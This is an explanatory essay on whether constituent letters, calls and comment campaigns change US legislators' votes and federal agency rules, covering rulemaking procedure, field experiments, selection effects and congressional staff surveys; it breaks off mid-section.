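# Do constituent letters and comment campaigns change regulatory decisions?

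## What would it mean for a letter or a comment to change a decision?

In the United States, people can write to a legislator about a bill, comment on a regulation that a federal agency has proposed, or urge a state official to enforce the law against a particular company. Some do this on their own, while others join campaigns organised by advocacy groups, trade associations or businesses, which sometimes produce hundreds of thousands of near-identical messages about one decision. Organisers tell people that their letters matter. Testing that claim requires working out what the official would have done without the letters, which can't be observed directly.

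### Legislators, agencies and elected enforcers

A legislator may vote for any reason, including conviction, party loyalty, a favour owed or a guess about the next election. No statute requires a senator to explain a vote. Letters, emails and calls go to the legislator's office, where staff read and sort them and decide what to pass on. Even a message that contains no argument can be useful to a legislator who wants to win re-election, because it shows that at least one voter cared enough to write.

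A federal agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has much less freedom. Congress passes a statute, and the agency writes the detailed, legally binding rules to carry it out. The agency must justify each rule by its legal authority and by the rulemaking record, which consists of comments, scientific data, expert opinions and facts, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). People send the agency written comments, usually through the website Regulations.gov. Unelected officials read the comments, which go into the docket, the public file of the rulemaking.

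The main example of an elected enforcer is the state attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, who enforces consumer law and supervises charities. Voters elect the attorney general in most states. An attorney general needs a legal basis for a case but has wide choice about which cases to pursue. People send the office complaints, letters and petitions, but there is usually no public docket where outsiders can look up what became of them.

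Messages also differ in the kind of information they give an official. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, whose dissertation covers public campaigns aimed at agencies, separates technical from political information in his *List of Key Terms*. Technical information is a scientific or legal fact that may change an official's beliefs about what a policy would do. Political information concerns the context of the decision, including how many people hold a view, how strongly they hold it, and which members of Congress agree. A legislator can openly act on either kind. An agency has to defend its rule on law and evidence, but political information may still influence it indirectly. Judge-Lord's dissertation chapter *Policy Influence* notes that some form letters include a line for copying in the sender's member of Congress, who may then write to the agency. A comment that doesn't persuade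 the agency's staff could still change the rule that way.

### How a federal agency makes a rule

Comments on federal rules belong to a procedure called notice-and-comment rulemaking, which the Administrative Procedure Act lays down. Harvard EELP's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025), from the university's Environmental and Energy Law Program, gives the sequence:

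1. The agency drafts a notice of proposed rulemaking, which states its legal authority and what it wants to do.
2. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the draft if the rule is "significant", for example because it will probably affect the economy by at least $100 million or because it raises novel legal or policy issues.
3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 90 days.
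4. Staff review the comments and prepare the final rule. The agency must answer significant comments, meaning those that raise a point important enough for a court to expect a reply.
5. The White House office reviews significant rules a second time.
6. The agency publishes the final rule with a preamble explaining it, and generally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Congress can still vote to disapprove a major rule.

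An agency that wants to amend or repeal a rule generally has to go through the same steps.

A comment can change a rule only so much, because courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that affected people could have anticipated it. A commenter who convinces the agency that its whole approach is wrong may therefore get a new proposal or a withdrawal instead of a rewritten rule. Earlier conversations with interest groups and regulated companies may also lead an agency to rule out some options before the public sees a draft. *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure* (2016) describes agencies gathering information from these groups, in meetings and casual phone calls that rarely become public, while they are still deciding which options to consider.

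Agencies can issue some rules without taking comment first. An agency can claim "good cause", such as an emergency, and issue an interim final rule that takes effect at once and collects comments afterwards. Rules about grants, benefits and contracts are exempt by statute from the comment requirement. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes agencies reading such exceptions more broadly than before. In March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services dropped its 1971 policy of taking public comment on rules about grants, benefits and contracts despite the exemption. An agency may also publish a request for information, a call for public views that need not lead to a rule, so there may be no decision for a comment to change.

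### Letters, campaigns, acknowledgment and influence

A form letter is a message that an organisation writes and many people send with few or no changes. A personalized letter is one that the sender wrote or substantially changed, usually with their own reasons or local facts. A mass comment campaign is a set of identical or nearly identical comments that a sponsor organises on one rule.

Researchers define comment campaigns differently, which matters when comparing their counts. Judge-Lord treats a comment as a mass comment if it shares a substantial amount of text with 99 others, or if one organisation uploaded it in a batch of 100 or more. Potter, in Brookings' *More than spam?* (2017), uses the EPA's labels, under which as few as three matching comments can count as a campaign. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure,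 uses an even broader definition in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), where "mass comments" covers any large volume of comments from the public, identical or not.

A letter or comment influences a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Influence is easily confused with acknowledgment, which is an agency's mention of or reply to a comment, whether or not the rule changes. An agency that describes a request in a rule's preamble and explains why it refused has acknowledged the request without being influenced by it. A legislator who switches a vote because of the mail, but never mentions it, has been influenced without acknowledging anything. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (Libgober and Rashin, 2023) notes that scholars have long wondered whether agencies' displays of responsiveness are just for show.

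Judge-Lord calls getting what one asked for "lobbying success". This is distinct from influence, because a group can win for reasons that have nothing to do with its own efforts.

### Ten thousand comments about a space heater

Suppose an agency proposes giving makers of electric space heaters six months to add a tip-over switch. A trade association runs a campaign, and 10,000 people file comments asking for twelve months. The final rule allows twelve, and the agency writes in the preamble that it agrees with the many commenters who wanted more time. The campaign appears to have changed the decision.

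Suppose the docket leaves out what happened before the proposal. The agency's engineers had warned that testing laboratories could not certify the switches in six months, and the agency's leaders had settled on twelve. They proposed six so that they would have something to concede. The senders got an acknowledgment and the deadline they wanted, but they had no influence, because the rule would have allowed twelve months without any comments. Real agencies may do something similar. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* cites a 2007 paper by Shapiro for the possibility that agencies "over-propose" so that they can appear responsive once the uproar starts.

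Let $P$ be the proposed deadline, $Y_1$ the final deadline with the comments, and $Y_0$ the final deadline the agency would have chosen without them. The comments' influence is $Y_1 - Y_0$, but someone reading the docket can calculate only $Y_1 - P$. The two are equal only if $Y_0 = P$, meaning the agency would otherwise have finalised its proposal unchanged. Nobody observes $Y_0$, which is why Potter calls detecting the influence of lobbying "a notoriously elusive exercise".

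A researcher can also miss influence that did occur. Suppose the agency wanted a six-month deadline but remembered the trade association's last campaign and proposed twelve months to avoid a fight. The final rule also allows twelve. Someone comparing the two texts would find no change and record no influence, although the prospect of a campaign doubled the deadline. The cause was the association's known ability to produce comments, and perhaps the earlier campaigns that made it known. No comment on this rule could have caused the longer deadline, because nobody had written one yet. Judge-Lord's concluding chapter offers this kind of anticipation as a hypothesis about why prominent rules might be hard to change after the draft stage.

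An agency that expects pressure can also make itself harder to influence. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* discusses work by Potter, who argues that agencies facing interest-group pressure strategically propose complicated rules and keep the rulemaking period short.

Finally, a campaign may ask an agency to keep its proposal unchanged. If manufacturers were about to persuade the agency to move from six months to twelve, and public support helps it stay at six, the campaign has affected the decision even though the text is unchanged.

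| What happened (deadlines in months) | Final deadline without a campaign | Proposed | Final | Visible change | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments persuade the agency | 6 | 6 | 12 | +6 | +6 |
| The agency had planned the change anyway | 12 | 6 | 12 | +6 | 0 |
| The agency softens the proposal in advance | 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 | +6 (from the expected campaign) |
| Supporters help the agency hold firm | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

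Real persuasion and a planned concession look the same in every column that the public can see.

### Why counting wins does not help

Studying hundreds of rules does not remove these errors, because organisations choose where to campaign. Suppose a group campaigns on 20 rules where it already has a 70% chance of getting what it wants, and stays out of 80 rules where its chance is 20%. If its campaigns have no effect, it will still win about 14 of the 20 and 16 of the 80, so its win rate will be three and a half times as high where it campaigned. This misleading correlation is called a selection effect, and it arises because the rules that attract campaigns already differ from the rest. Selection can also make a useful tactic look useless if a group saves its campaigns for rules where it has almost no chance of winning.

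Groups also campaign for different reasons. Judge-Lord expects businesses to mobilise the public only when they think it will change the policy, whereas public interest groups have other motives as well. One, according to Potter, is to show members that the group is fighting for them, which may encourage them to donate. So if business campaigns won more often than environmental ones, that would not establish that officials find business campaigns more persuasive.

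### What an experiment can do

A randomized experiment deals with selection by letting chance decide who receives the letters. If 200 legislators will vote on the same bill, a researcher can draw 100 names by lot and have constituents write only to those. The two groups should then be alike on average in party, prior opinion and everything else, measured or not, so the uncontacted group can stand in for the missing $Y_0$. If 60 of the contacted legislators vote yes and 50 of the others do, the best estimate is that the letters raised support by ten percentage points. Luck could easily produce such a gap in groups this small, so the researcher also has to work out how often it would. The method cannot identify which legislators changed their minds, and its estimate can be wrong if the contacted legislators talk to the rest.

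This would be very hard to do with real rules. Each rule gets one decision from one agency, so there is no comparison case. A researcher could spread the lottery over many rules, but would need an organisation willing to let chance decide which rules it campaigned on. Even then, anyone can file a comment, so other groups could campaign on the rules the researcher wanted to leave without a campaign. Companies would also go on talking to officials in private. And if an agency had softened its draft because it expected opposition, it would have done so before the lottery took place. A researcher could feasibly run a smaller experiment by randomly varying the wording of comments on one docket and recording which ones the agency cites, but this would measure whether the agency acknowledges comments, not whether they change its decision.

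### Ranking the evidence

Field experiments deserve the most weight because they measure what happens without the letter or comment, which other methods have to assume. They work best for studying legislators, since many legislators vote on the same question at the same time.

The next method is to compare the draft of a rule with the final version, since agencies publish both in full. Researchers identify what each lobbying coalition (the organisations asking for the same outcome on the same rule) wanted, then check whether it appears in the final text. Judge-Lord does this by hand for a random sample of rules and uses software to compare texts on a larger scale. These comparisons cover many decisions and rest on public documents, but taken alone they measure only success, and they are open to every error in the heater example. They are more convincing when a researcher follows the same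 organisation across rules on which it did and did not campaign. This controls for lasting differences between organisations, but not for an organisation's choice to campaign where it thinks it can win.

Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. The people who open the mail can describe which letters reach their employer and which get filed, but they can only say whether they believe those letters changed a decision. They may not know why their employer made it, and an office that depends on public goodwill has a reason to claim that it listens.

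Case histories are the weakest guide to what letters usually achieve, because writers favor campaigns that were followed by a victory, which make better stories. For a single decision, though, a well-documented case history can be better evidence than any other method provides. A dated memo showing that the agency's leaders had made their decision twelve months before they published the proposal would settle the heater question, which comparing the draft with the final rule could not do.

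## Do letters and calls change how legislators vote?

In two field experiments, one in New Hampshire and one in Michigan, researchers randomly chose which state legislators would hear from constituents about a bill. In both, the contacted legislators were more likely to support the bill, by an estimated 20 percentage points in New Hampshire and 12 in Michigan. These are large effects for a few emails or calls, but each estimate comes from a single issue and fewer than 150 legislators, and neither experiment took place in Congress.

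### Emails about smoking in New Hampshire

Daniel Bergan, a political communication researcher at Michigan State University, worked with Clean Air Works for New Hampshire, a coalition campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. According to Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, Bergan randomly assigned 120 state legislators to a treatment or control group. The coalition used email software to direct its supporters' messages only to the treatment group, and Bergan compared the two groups on two pivotal votes. The experiment left out most of the legislature's 424 members.

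Bergan later told MSUToday, the university's news site, that the emails had raised support on those votes by an estimated 20 points. Michael Dickens writes in *Writing Your Representatives* that legislators received an average of only three emails each.

With only 120 legislators, chance can change the result substantially. Suppose each group had 60 members and about half voted yes. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, would be about nine points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2 to 38 points. Controlling for party and past votes can narrow that range. But a study this small reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so the 20-point estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

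Bergan published the experiment in 2009. He suggested in the paper's conclusion that phone calls might work better than emails, partly because polls showed that legislators paid more attention to calls and visits. Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reprints that conclusion.

### Calls about bullying in Michigan

In 2011, Bergan and his colleague Richard Cole worked with the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan to test phone calls (*Call Your Legislator*, 2014). The Alliance was campaigning for a bill requiring every school district to have an anti-bullying policy. A political consulting firm phoned people in the targeted legislators' districts, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote yes. The firm put those who agreed straight through to the legislator's office. It aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls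 per legislator, depending on the group, spread over two weeks. Legislators in the control group got none.

Before randomly assigning the 148 legislators to four groups, Bergan and Cole sorted them by chamber, party, education committee membership, sponsorship of the bill, past voting on bullying and the Republican vote in their district. This prevented imbalances such as most of the bill's sponsors ending up in one group by chance. They then checked whether party, ideology and other characteristics predicted a legislator's group, and found no significant relationship (p = 0.92 across the four groups, and 0.70 with the three treatment groups combined).

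The targeted legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill on final passage. This estimate is again very uncertain. Even with a standard error of five points, which would be good for a sample of 148, the range would be about 2 to 22 points.

More calls brought no visible gain in support. Bergan and Cole suggest that on a low-profile state issue, a legislator may learn more about public opinion from getting any calls at all than from the number of calls. According to Dickens, the effect was slightly weaker in the 65-call group than in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison between groups is much weaker evidence than the overall result. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had only about 37 members, and the standard error of a difference between two of them would be around ten points. The experiment could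 therefore have missed a ten-point gain from tripling the calls. No group had a target below 22 calls, so the experiment also can't show whether two or three would have been enough.

Bergan and Cole also tested whether any of ten characteristics, including gender, ideology, seniority and the closeness of the last election, made legislators more likely to respond. Only party seemed to matter, and that result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive.

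The bill attracted little organised campaigning, although at least one conservative Christian group opposed it and some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights. Bergan, in an article for a London School of Economics blog, calls bullying a "relatively low salience issue", meaning few voters were following it. But the state senate had passed an earlier version that drew criticism for exempting some behavior from its definition of bullying, and Bergan and Cole think media attention to that version may have pushed senators towards the later bill.

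### Why a few calls might be enough

One explanation is that state legislators often don't know what their constituents think. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in an experiment published in 2011. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008, then gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with district opinion. Nobody had urged them to vote either way, so the information alone seems to have changed votes.

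A handful of calls may work as a crude substitute for such a survey. But the Michigan callers were a one-sided sample, because the firm connected only people who had agreed to support the bill. They would have pushed a legislator towards voting yes even in a district where most voters opposed it. Letters can therefore influence a vote without making it more representative.

Legislators in the New Mexico experiment may also have passed on what they learned, in which case the simple comparison would understate the effect. Alexander Coppock, a political scientist at Yale, reanalysed the experiment in 2014 and concluded that the total effect was nearly twice the original estimate once he counted this spillover. He withdrew that conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2017) because a coding error had made all legislators look equally close to one another ideologically. In the corrected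 analysis, the best estimate of the spillover was a 15-point drop in support for the bill, with a 95% interval from a drop of 32.5 points to a rise of 20. The experiment was too small to detect spillovers reliably.

Legislators who know what their constituents want may still vote differently. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka, 2024) compared 4,094 votes by state legislators on 32 laws in nine states with the results of referendums on the same laws. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. Their own ideology was the main explanation for their votes, and constituent opinion came second.

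The published version, Matsusaka (2025), finds little support for theories in which legislators follow constituents to win re-election. This makes it less likely that letters work mainly by making legislators fear losing their seats. If they did, calls should also matter most to legislators in close races, but Bergan and Cole found no sign of this. A better guess is that calls sway legislators who have no firm view of a bill and are looking for a reason to decide.

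### When lobbyists do the talking

If legislators lack information, they might also change their positions when lobbyists supply it. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) tested this in *The Limits of Lobbying* with four experiments involving three lobbyists in two state legislatures, and found no effect in any of them.

In the first experiment, a disabled veteran who volunteered as an advocate met legislators in a Southern state and briefed them on randomly chosen bills to help veterans. Camp and colleagues counted how often legislators cosponsored the bills, a public sign of support. The rate was 13.5% for the briefed group and 16.3% for the control group. After adjusting for differences between the bills, the researchers estimated the effect at −1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The 95% interval runs from about −5 to +3, so an effect on cosponsorship as large as Michigan's 12 points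 on votes is very unlikely.

The other three experiments took place in a Northern state. A college's in-house lobbyist sent legislators research on two education programs, in two successive years, and the president of a trade association later emailed them about student aid. The experiments measured whether legislators tweeted their support. The estimated effects were −1.4, −0.9 and 0 percentage points. These tests are less informative. In the two college experiments, the control group also got an email asking for a tweet, so the comparison measures the effect of the research, not of hearing from a lobbyist. In the last experiment, no legislator in either group tweeted.

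A legislative staff member gave some of the Southern legislators the same information as the veteran did, and those legislators cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than a lobbyist. But the lottery happened to give the staffer two of the more popular bills. Adjusting for this cuts the effect to 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, which is weak evidence by itself. The effect is more believable because Zelizer had found one of about five points for the same staffer a year earlier.

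None of this contradicts the Michigan result, because the lobbyists were offering policy expertise, while the Michigan callers showed that some voters cared about the bill. Camp and colleagues report that in an experiment by Yan (2020), a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. This is the closest thing to a replication of the Michigan experiment, and it supports the finding only tentatively.

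Lobbyists can be persuasive in other settings. In an experiment reported in *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez, Sadhwani and colleagues, 2022), a lobbying firm increased legislators' public support for a policy by meeting officials outside the office. Camp and colleagues put the increase at 12 points and say the lobbyists achieved it by taking legislative staff to dinner, while lobbying them in the capitol building had no effect.

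Camp and colleagues also raise what statisticians call the piranha problem. Party leaders, lobbyists, news coverage and phone calls can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same votes, so legislators must ignore most appeals most of the time. This is a good reason to doubt that effects of 12 or 20 points are typical. Bergan may have picked issues on which legislators were unusually easy to influence.

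### Small districts and quiet bills

A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, as Dickens points out. Three emails are therefore one for every 1,000 constituents. Michigan has about 68,000 people per legislator, so 22 calls are roughly one for every 3,000. A US House district has about 780,000 people, so matching the Michigan rate would take around 250 calls per member.

In a congressional office, those calls would also compete with far more messages. Dickens cites a figure of 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week for a typical member of Congress in 2013, and thinks it may be about 3,000 today. Twenty-two calls over two weeks would have been about 1% of a member's messages in 2013 and would be less than half a percent at 3,000 a week. A congressional office might not notice calls that a Michigan office might remember.

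Bergan expects smaller effects on more publicised and polarising issues, and newer records from New Hampshire fit that expectation. The state's House of Representatives lets people register online for or against a bill before a committee hearing, and they did so more than 170,000 times in 2025. The nonprofit Citizens Count compared these sign-ins with the committees' recommendations in *Want to influence votes in the NH House?*. Committees sided with the majority of sign-ins after 49% of hearings, and less often on bills that attracted more people.

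| Online sign-ins on a bill | Committee agreed with the majority |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | 64% |
| 10–99 | 48% |
| 100–999 | 37% |
| 1,000 or more | 27% |

This is the selection effect again, so it doesn't show that signing in backfires. The bills with more than 1,000 sign-ins were mostly about education and divisive social issues such as vaccines and abortion, on which legislators had probably made up their minds. The people signing in also favored 81% of the bills with a Democratic main sponsor but only 44% of those with a Republican one, in a House where Republicans generally had committee majorities. Still, large numbers of sign-ins clearly didn't win over these committees.

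Volume may also have lost its value as a signal. A thousand letters once showed that many people cared enough to write, or that an organisation had worked hard to recruit them. An extra email now takes almost no effort to send, and AI can write a different one for every sender. In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, Cluverius (2017) surveyed state legislators and found that message volume made no difference to their responses on high-profile issues and had a negative effect on low-profile ones. This fits Bergan's results if legislators see a few messages as genuine local concern and a flood as manufactured. But legislators may not vote the way they answer surveys.

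Party loyalty probably limits the effect too. The Michigan parties had no clearly opposed positions on bullying, so a legislator could please callers without defying party leaders. In New Hampshire, committees recommended 68% of bills with a Republican main sponsor and 43% of those with a Democratic one, and the sponsor's party predicted their recommendations better than the sign-ins did. But Matsusaka found no reliable link between party pressure and how often legislators matched their constituents. Nobody seems to have tested whether calls work when they ask a legislator to break with the party on a close vote.

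A campaign that simply asks its supporters to write may also send many of its messages to legislators who already agree. Broockman and Ryan (2016), in *Preaching to the Choir*, studied states whose two US senators belonged to different parties. In field experiments run by an interest group, people were more likely to sign a petition to the senator from their own party and to try to call that senator's office. The Michigan experiment avoided this problem because the consulting firm recruited callers in every targeted district, whichever party held the seat.

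Legislators may give less weight to messages from constituents who disagree with them. In surveys by Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes, which Bergan described to MSUToday, state and local officials rated a hypothetical letter writer as less knowledgeable when the writer disagreed with them.

### How many messages does it take to change an outcome?

Changing some votes matters only if it changes whether the bill passes. Dickens tried to estimate how many messages that takes, for readers deciding whether to join campaigns on animal welfare, AI safety or global poverty. The median estimate was 17,000 messages per changed outcome in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress.

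The estimate has three ingredients. Let $e$ be the number of percentage points by which one message raises one legislator's chance of voting yes, $N$ the number of legislators, and $q$ the chance that a one-point shift in the overall vote changes the outcome. The expected number of messages per changed outcome is

$$M = \frac{N}{e \times q}$$

In the short description of the model, Dickens multiplies the effect of a message by the number of legislators. The correct operation is division, because each message reaches only one legislator and so affects the overall vote less in a larger legislature.

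To be cautious, Dickens assumes a smaller effect than either experiment found. He uses congressional records to estimate how often a shift in votes would change an outcome. The calculation is easier to follow with the full Michigan effect, where $q$ has to be about 1.6% to produce his answer. With his smaller effect, $q$ would have to be higher.

1. Twenty-two calls raise a legislator's chance of voting yes by 12 points, so each call is worth about 0.55 points.
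2. Dividing by 148 legislators, each call moves the overall vote by about 0.0037 points.
3. Multiplying by 1.6% gives a chance of about 0.006% that one call changes the outcome, or 1 in 17,000.

Dickens converts the state estimate into one for Congress by scaling it up by population and then doubling it, because Congress gets more attention and probably more messages per person. Scaling by population assumes that a message loses influence in proportion to the size of the district. The United States has about 34 times as many people as Michigan, so the calculation should give 17,000 × 34 × 2, or about 1.2 million. The published 2.2 million implies a starting state about half Michigan's size, though Dickens uses Michigan as the example of a medium-sized state. The doubling is a judgement call. If Congress were ten times harder to influence instead of twice, the 2.2 million would become 11 million.

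Dickens puts the median cost at $440,000 in Michigan and $58 million in Congress, though most of this depends on how one values volunteers' time. The 90% ranges are wide, from 6,200 to 130,000 messages in Michigan and from 810,000 to 17 million in Congress. Dickens also warns that the model only covers campaigns of normal size. In the model, 19,000 messages would give a 1% chance of changing a vote in Congress, but sending millions would not guarantee a result.

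The answer depends heavily on the assumed effect, and even more on how that effect builds up across calls. The table keeps $q$ at 1.6% and uses Dickens's ratio between Michigan and Congress.

| Assumption | Calls made in Michigan | Chance of changing the outcome | Messages per changed outcome, Michigan | Messages per changed outcome, Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 points, built up evenly over 22 calls | 3,256 | 19% | 17,000 | 2.2 million |
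| Effect halved to 6 points | 3,256 | 10% | 34,000 | 4.4 million |
| First call has the full 12-point effect, and the campaign stops there | 148 | 19% | 770 | 100,000 |
| No gain after 22 calls, but the campaign makes 65 | 9,620 | 19% | 50,000 | 6.5 million |

If the effect is half as large, a campaign needs twice as many messages. If the effect levels off, the average is no longer a useful guide. If only the first call to each legislator matters, 148 calls achieve the full effect and any more add nothing. If the effect stops growing at 22 calls per legislator, a campaign that continues to 65 makes about three times as many calls with no added effect. In both cases the chance of changing the outcome never rises above 19%, however many people call. The Michigan results fit this pattern better than an effect that keeps growing with every call, although the groups were too small to be sure.

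The third row of the table is the hardest to believe for Congress. Members will have heard from both sides on any prominent bill long before a new campaign begins. If the effect has levelled off by then, an extra message adds almost nothing, and the true number could be far above 2.2 million.

The estimate also averages over many votes, most of which are not close. An organiser who knows where a bill stands can do much better than the average. Suppose a bill in the Michigan House is two votes short and 20 members are undecided. Making 22 calls to each takes 440 calls, and if the 12-point effect holds for this group, the campaign can expect to gain 2.4 votes. The same 440 calls would not be enough to pass a bill 30 votes short, or one that the leadership never brings to the floor.

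## Does a personal letter count for more than a form letter?

Congressional staff say a personal letter counts for much more than a form letter. In a 2010 survey, 19% of staff said individualized emails had a lot of influence on an undecided member of Congress, while 1% said the same of form emails. But no experiment seems to have compared their effects on votes, and staff may not be good judges of those effects. Congressional offices also process letters in ways that remove much of what makes them personal.

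### What happens to a letter in a congressional office

Congress receives more than 50 million emails a year, and some House offices get over 180,000, according to estimates in *From electric typewriters to AI, constituent engagement has changed* (Fitch, 2025). That is about 700 emails every working day for those offices, and a House member can employ at most 18 full-time staff. Fitch used to run the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices.

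Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, interviewed 18 senior aides and found that offices process their mail in much the same way:

1. Staff log every call, email and letter in a database.
2. They sort the messages into batches by issue, such as health care or trade.
3. They count how many people want the member to vote for or against a bill. Senior aides often include these totals when they recommend a vote.
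4. At weekly meetings, staff and the member review which issues have drawn the most mail, which helps the office decide what to work on.

Much of a personal letter's content is lost when congressional staff log it. Samantha McDonald, then a doctoral student, surveyed staff in 26 offices and summarised the results in LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*. Staff typically logged a message with a label such as "Pro/Con H.R. X", and their software limited what else they could record. They may log a nurse's two-page letter about a bill's effect on her hospital as a "con", the same label they would give a form letter opposing the bill.

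Most senders then get a stock reply. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Summary of Constituent Correspondence Tactics* advises offices to add extra detail to no more than 30% of replies and to send something more generic to everyone else. A fast answer usually means that the office already had a suitable text. In surveys that Fitch and Goldschmidt carried out for the foundation and reported in *Communicating with Congress* (2005), 85% of House correspondence staff said their office answered emails within three weeks when it had a text ready, but only 46% said it did when someone had to write a new one.

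Form messages usually get counted too, at least in the House. When Fitch and Goldschmidt asked about mail that agreed with the member's position, only 4% of House correspondence staff said their office neither counted nor answered form emails. In the Senate, the figure was 16% for form emails and 36% for form postcards and telegrams, although only 25 Senate offices took part.

Beyond the totals, the member depends on staff to pass on individual letters. Canadian members seem comfortable with this arrangement. *Echoes and Barriers* (Cloutier, 2026) surveyed 97 members of parliament and found that 78% trusted their staff's discretion over dealings with constituents. A personal letter has its best chance when staff choose what to pass on. An aide can take the nurse's letter into a meeting because it contains something the member hasn't heard, while the five-hundredth copy of a form letter only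 adds to the count.

Software may change this process. Ward told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that each office was still analysing trends in its mail by hand (*The Future of Constituent Engagement*, 2025). By August 2026, some congressional staff were using AI to sort their mail, according to The Washington Post (*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, 2026). House guidance forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot, but many of the aides the newspaper interviewed didn't know the rules.

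### What staff say

The best-known figures come from the Congressional Management Foundation's *Communicating with Congress* (2011). The foundation surveyed 260 congressional staff between October and December 2010. It asked 194 of them, all senior managers or people who handled mail, to suppose that their member "has not already arrived at a firm decision on an issue" and to rate how much influence various "advocacy strategies directed to the Washington office" might have on the decision. Fitch and Goldschmidt had asked 335 staff the same question in 2004 and 2005.

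| Type of message | A lot of influence, 2004–05 | A lot or some, 2004–05 | A lot of influence, 2010 | A lot or some, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualized postal letter | 44% | 96% | 20% | 90% |
| Individualized email | 34% | 94% | 19% | 88% |
| Form postal letter | 3% | 65% | 1% | 54% |
| Form email | 3% | 63% | 1% | 51% |

In 2010, staff gave personalized messages much more weight than form messages, and it made almost no difference whether a message came by post or email. Still, half of them thought form emails had some influence. Staff rated visits from constituents highest. 46% said these visits had a lot of influence, compared with 14% for phone calls and 8% for visits from lobbyists.

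In 2010, 53% of staff also agreed that most campaigns of identical messages went out without the constituents' knowledge or approval. An aide who believes this may doubt that 500 identical emails reflect the views of 500 people.

The Congressional Management Foundation later wrote in *More Research Demonstrates the Ineffectiveness of Mass Email Campaigns to Congress* that form campaigns were becoming less effective. The table is weak evidence for this because ratings for personal messages also fell. The top answer also changed from "a lot of influence" to "a lot of positive influence", which may have discouraged some people from choosing it. Fitch and Goldschmidt warned that their data were not representative.

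McDonald's survey is less encouraging about letters of any kind. Staff told her that most messages were uninformed, badly timed or unrelated to what the member was working on, and she concluded that constituent contact rarely influences policy. But as the foundation points out, she surveyed only junior staff. They may not be present when a senior aide uses the totals to recommend a vote.

State legislative offices gave similar answers in a 2004 study that Faunalytics' *Communicating With U.S. Legislators* summarises. Researchers working for an animal welfare charity interviewed 77 legislators and staff by phone in ten states. Nearly all found form letters annoying, but some offices still gave them the same weight as personal messages when they counted the mail. Offices gave a form email from a constituent higher priority than a personal message from outside the district.

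Newer surveys mostly cover other subjects. *State of the Congress 2024* (Congressional Management Foundation, 2024), for example, surveyed 138 senior staff about civility, capacity and how well Congress functions. So the usual advice to personalize letters rests largely on staff answers from more than fifteen years ago.

### Why staff may be wrong

Congressional offices have a reason to claim that they listen, which may have inflated their staff's survey answers. In 2010, more than 80% of staff said that personal letters, phone calls and even lobbyists' visits had at least some influence, so an answer of "some" may be little more than politeness.

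Workload might explain why personal messages scored so much higher than form messages, though politeness would not. Form campaigns make work for the people who answered the survey, and those people would like to receive fewer of them. One House aide told Fitch and Goldschmidt that flooding the office with form letters "does more harm than good". This may be true, but an overworked aide would want campaigners to believe it either way.

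The survey question also doesn't specify how many messages arrive, so one respondent may have compared a single personal email with a single form email, while another imagined thousands of form emails. It covers only undecided members, so the survey provides no estimate of how letters affect members who have already decided.

Staff can also be badly wrong about the public. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed senior aides, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors, and got 101 responses from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. The aides estimated the percentage of people in their district or state who supported each of five policies. The researchers compared these guesses with estimates of local opinion from large national surveys.

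Among the aides, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limiting carbon dioxide emissions. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. More experienced aides were no more accurate, and aides in close races generally weren't either. Yet over 80% of the aides had said that constituents' opinions or messages were very or extremely important to the advice they gave.

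Reading the mail more carefully might not help much, because the people who write are not typical. Neblo (2025) testified to Congress that 22% of US adults said they had contacted their member in the past year, but estimated the true figure at about one in seven. Education was one of the most consistent predictors of political engagement.

This is a good reason not to treat aides' confidence about which letters work as evidence, though they may still be right. They see their employer make decisions every week, whereas they rarely see a poll of the district.

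### What experiments have tested

In an experiment within the survey of senior aides, each aide imagined receiving letters about a bill. The researchers randomly varied the number of letters (2, 20 or 200), whether the wording was similar or different, and who had sent them. The aides then rated on four-point scales how likely they would be to mention the letters to the member, how much the letters would matter in their advice, and how representative the letters were of constituents' opinions.

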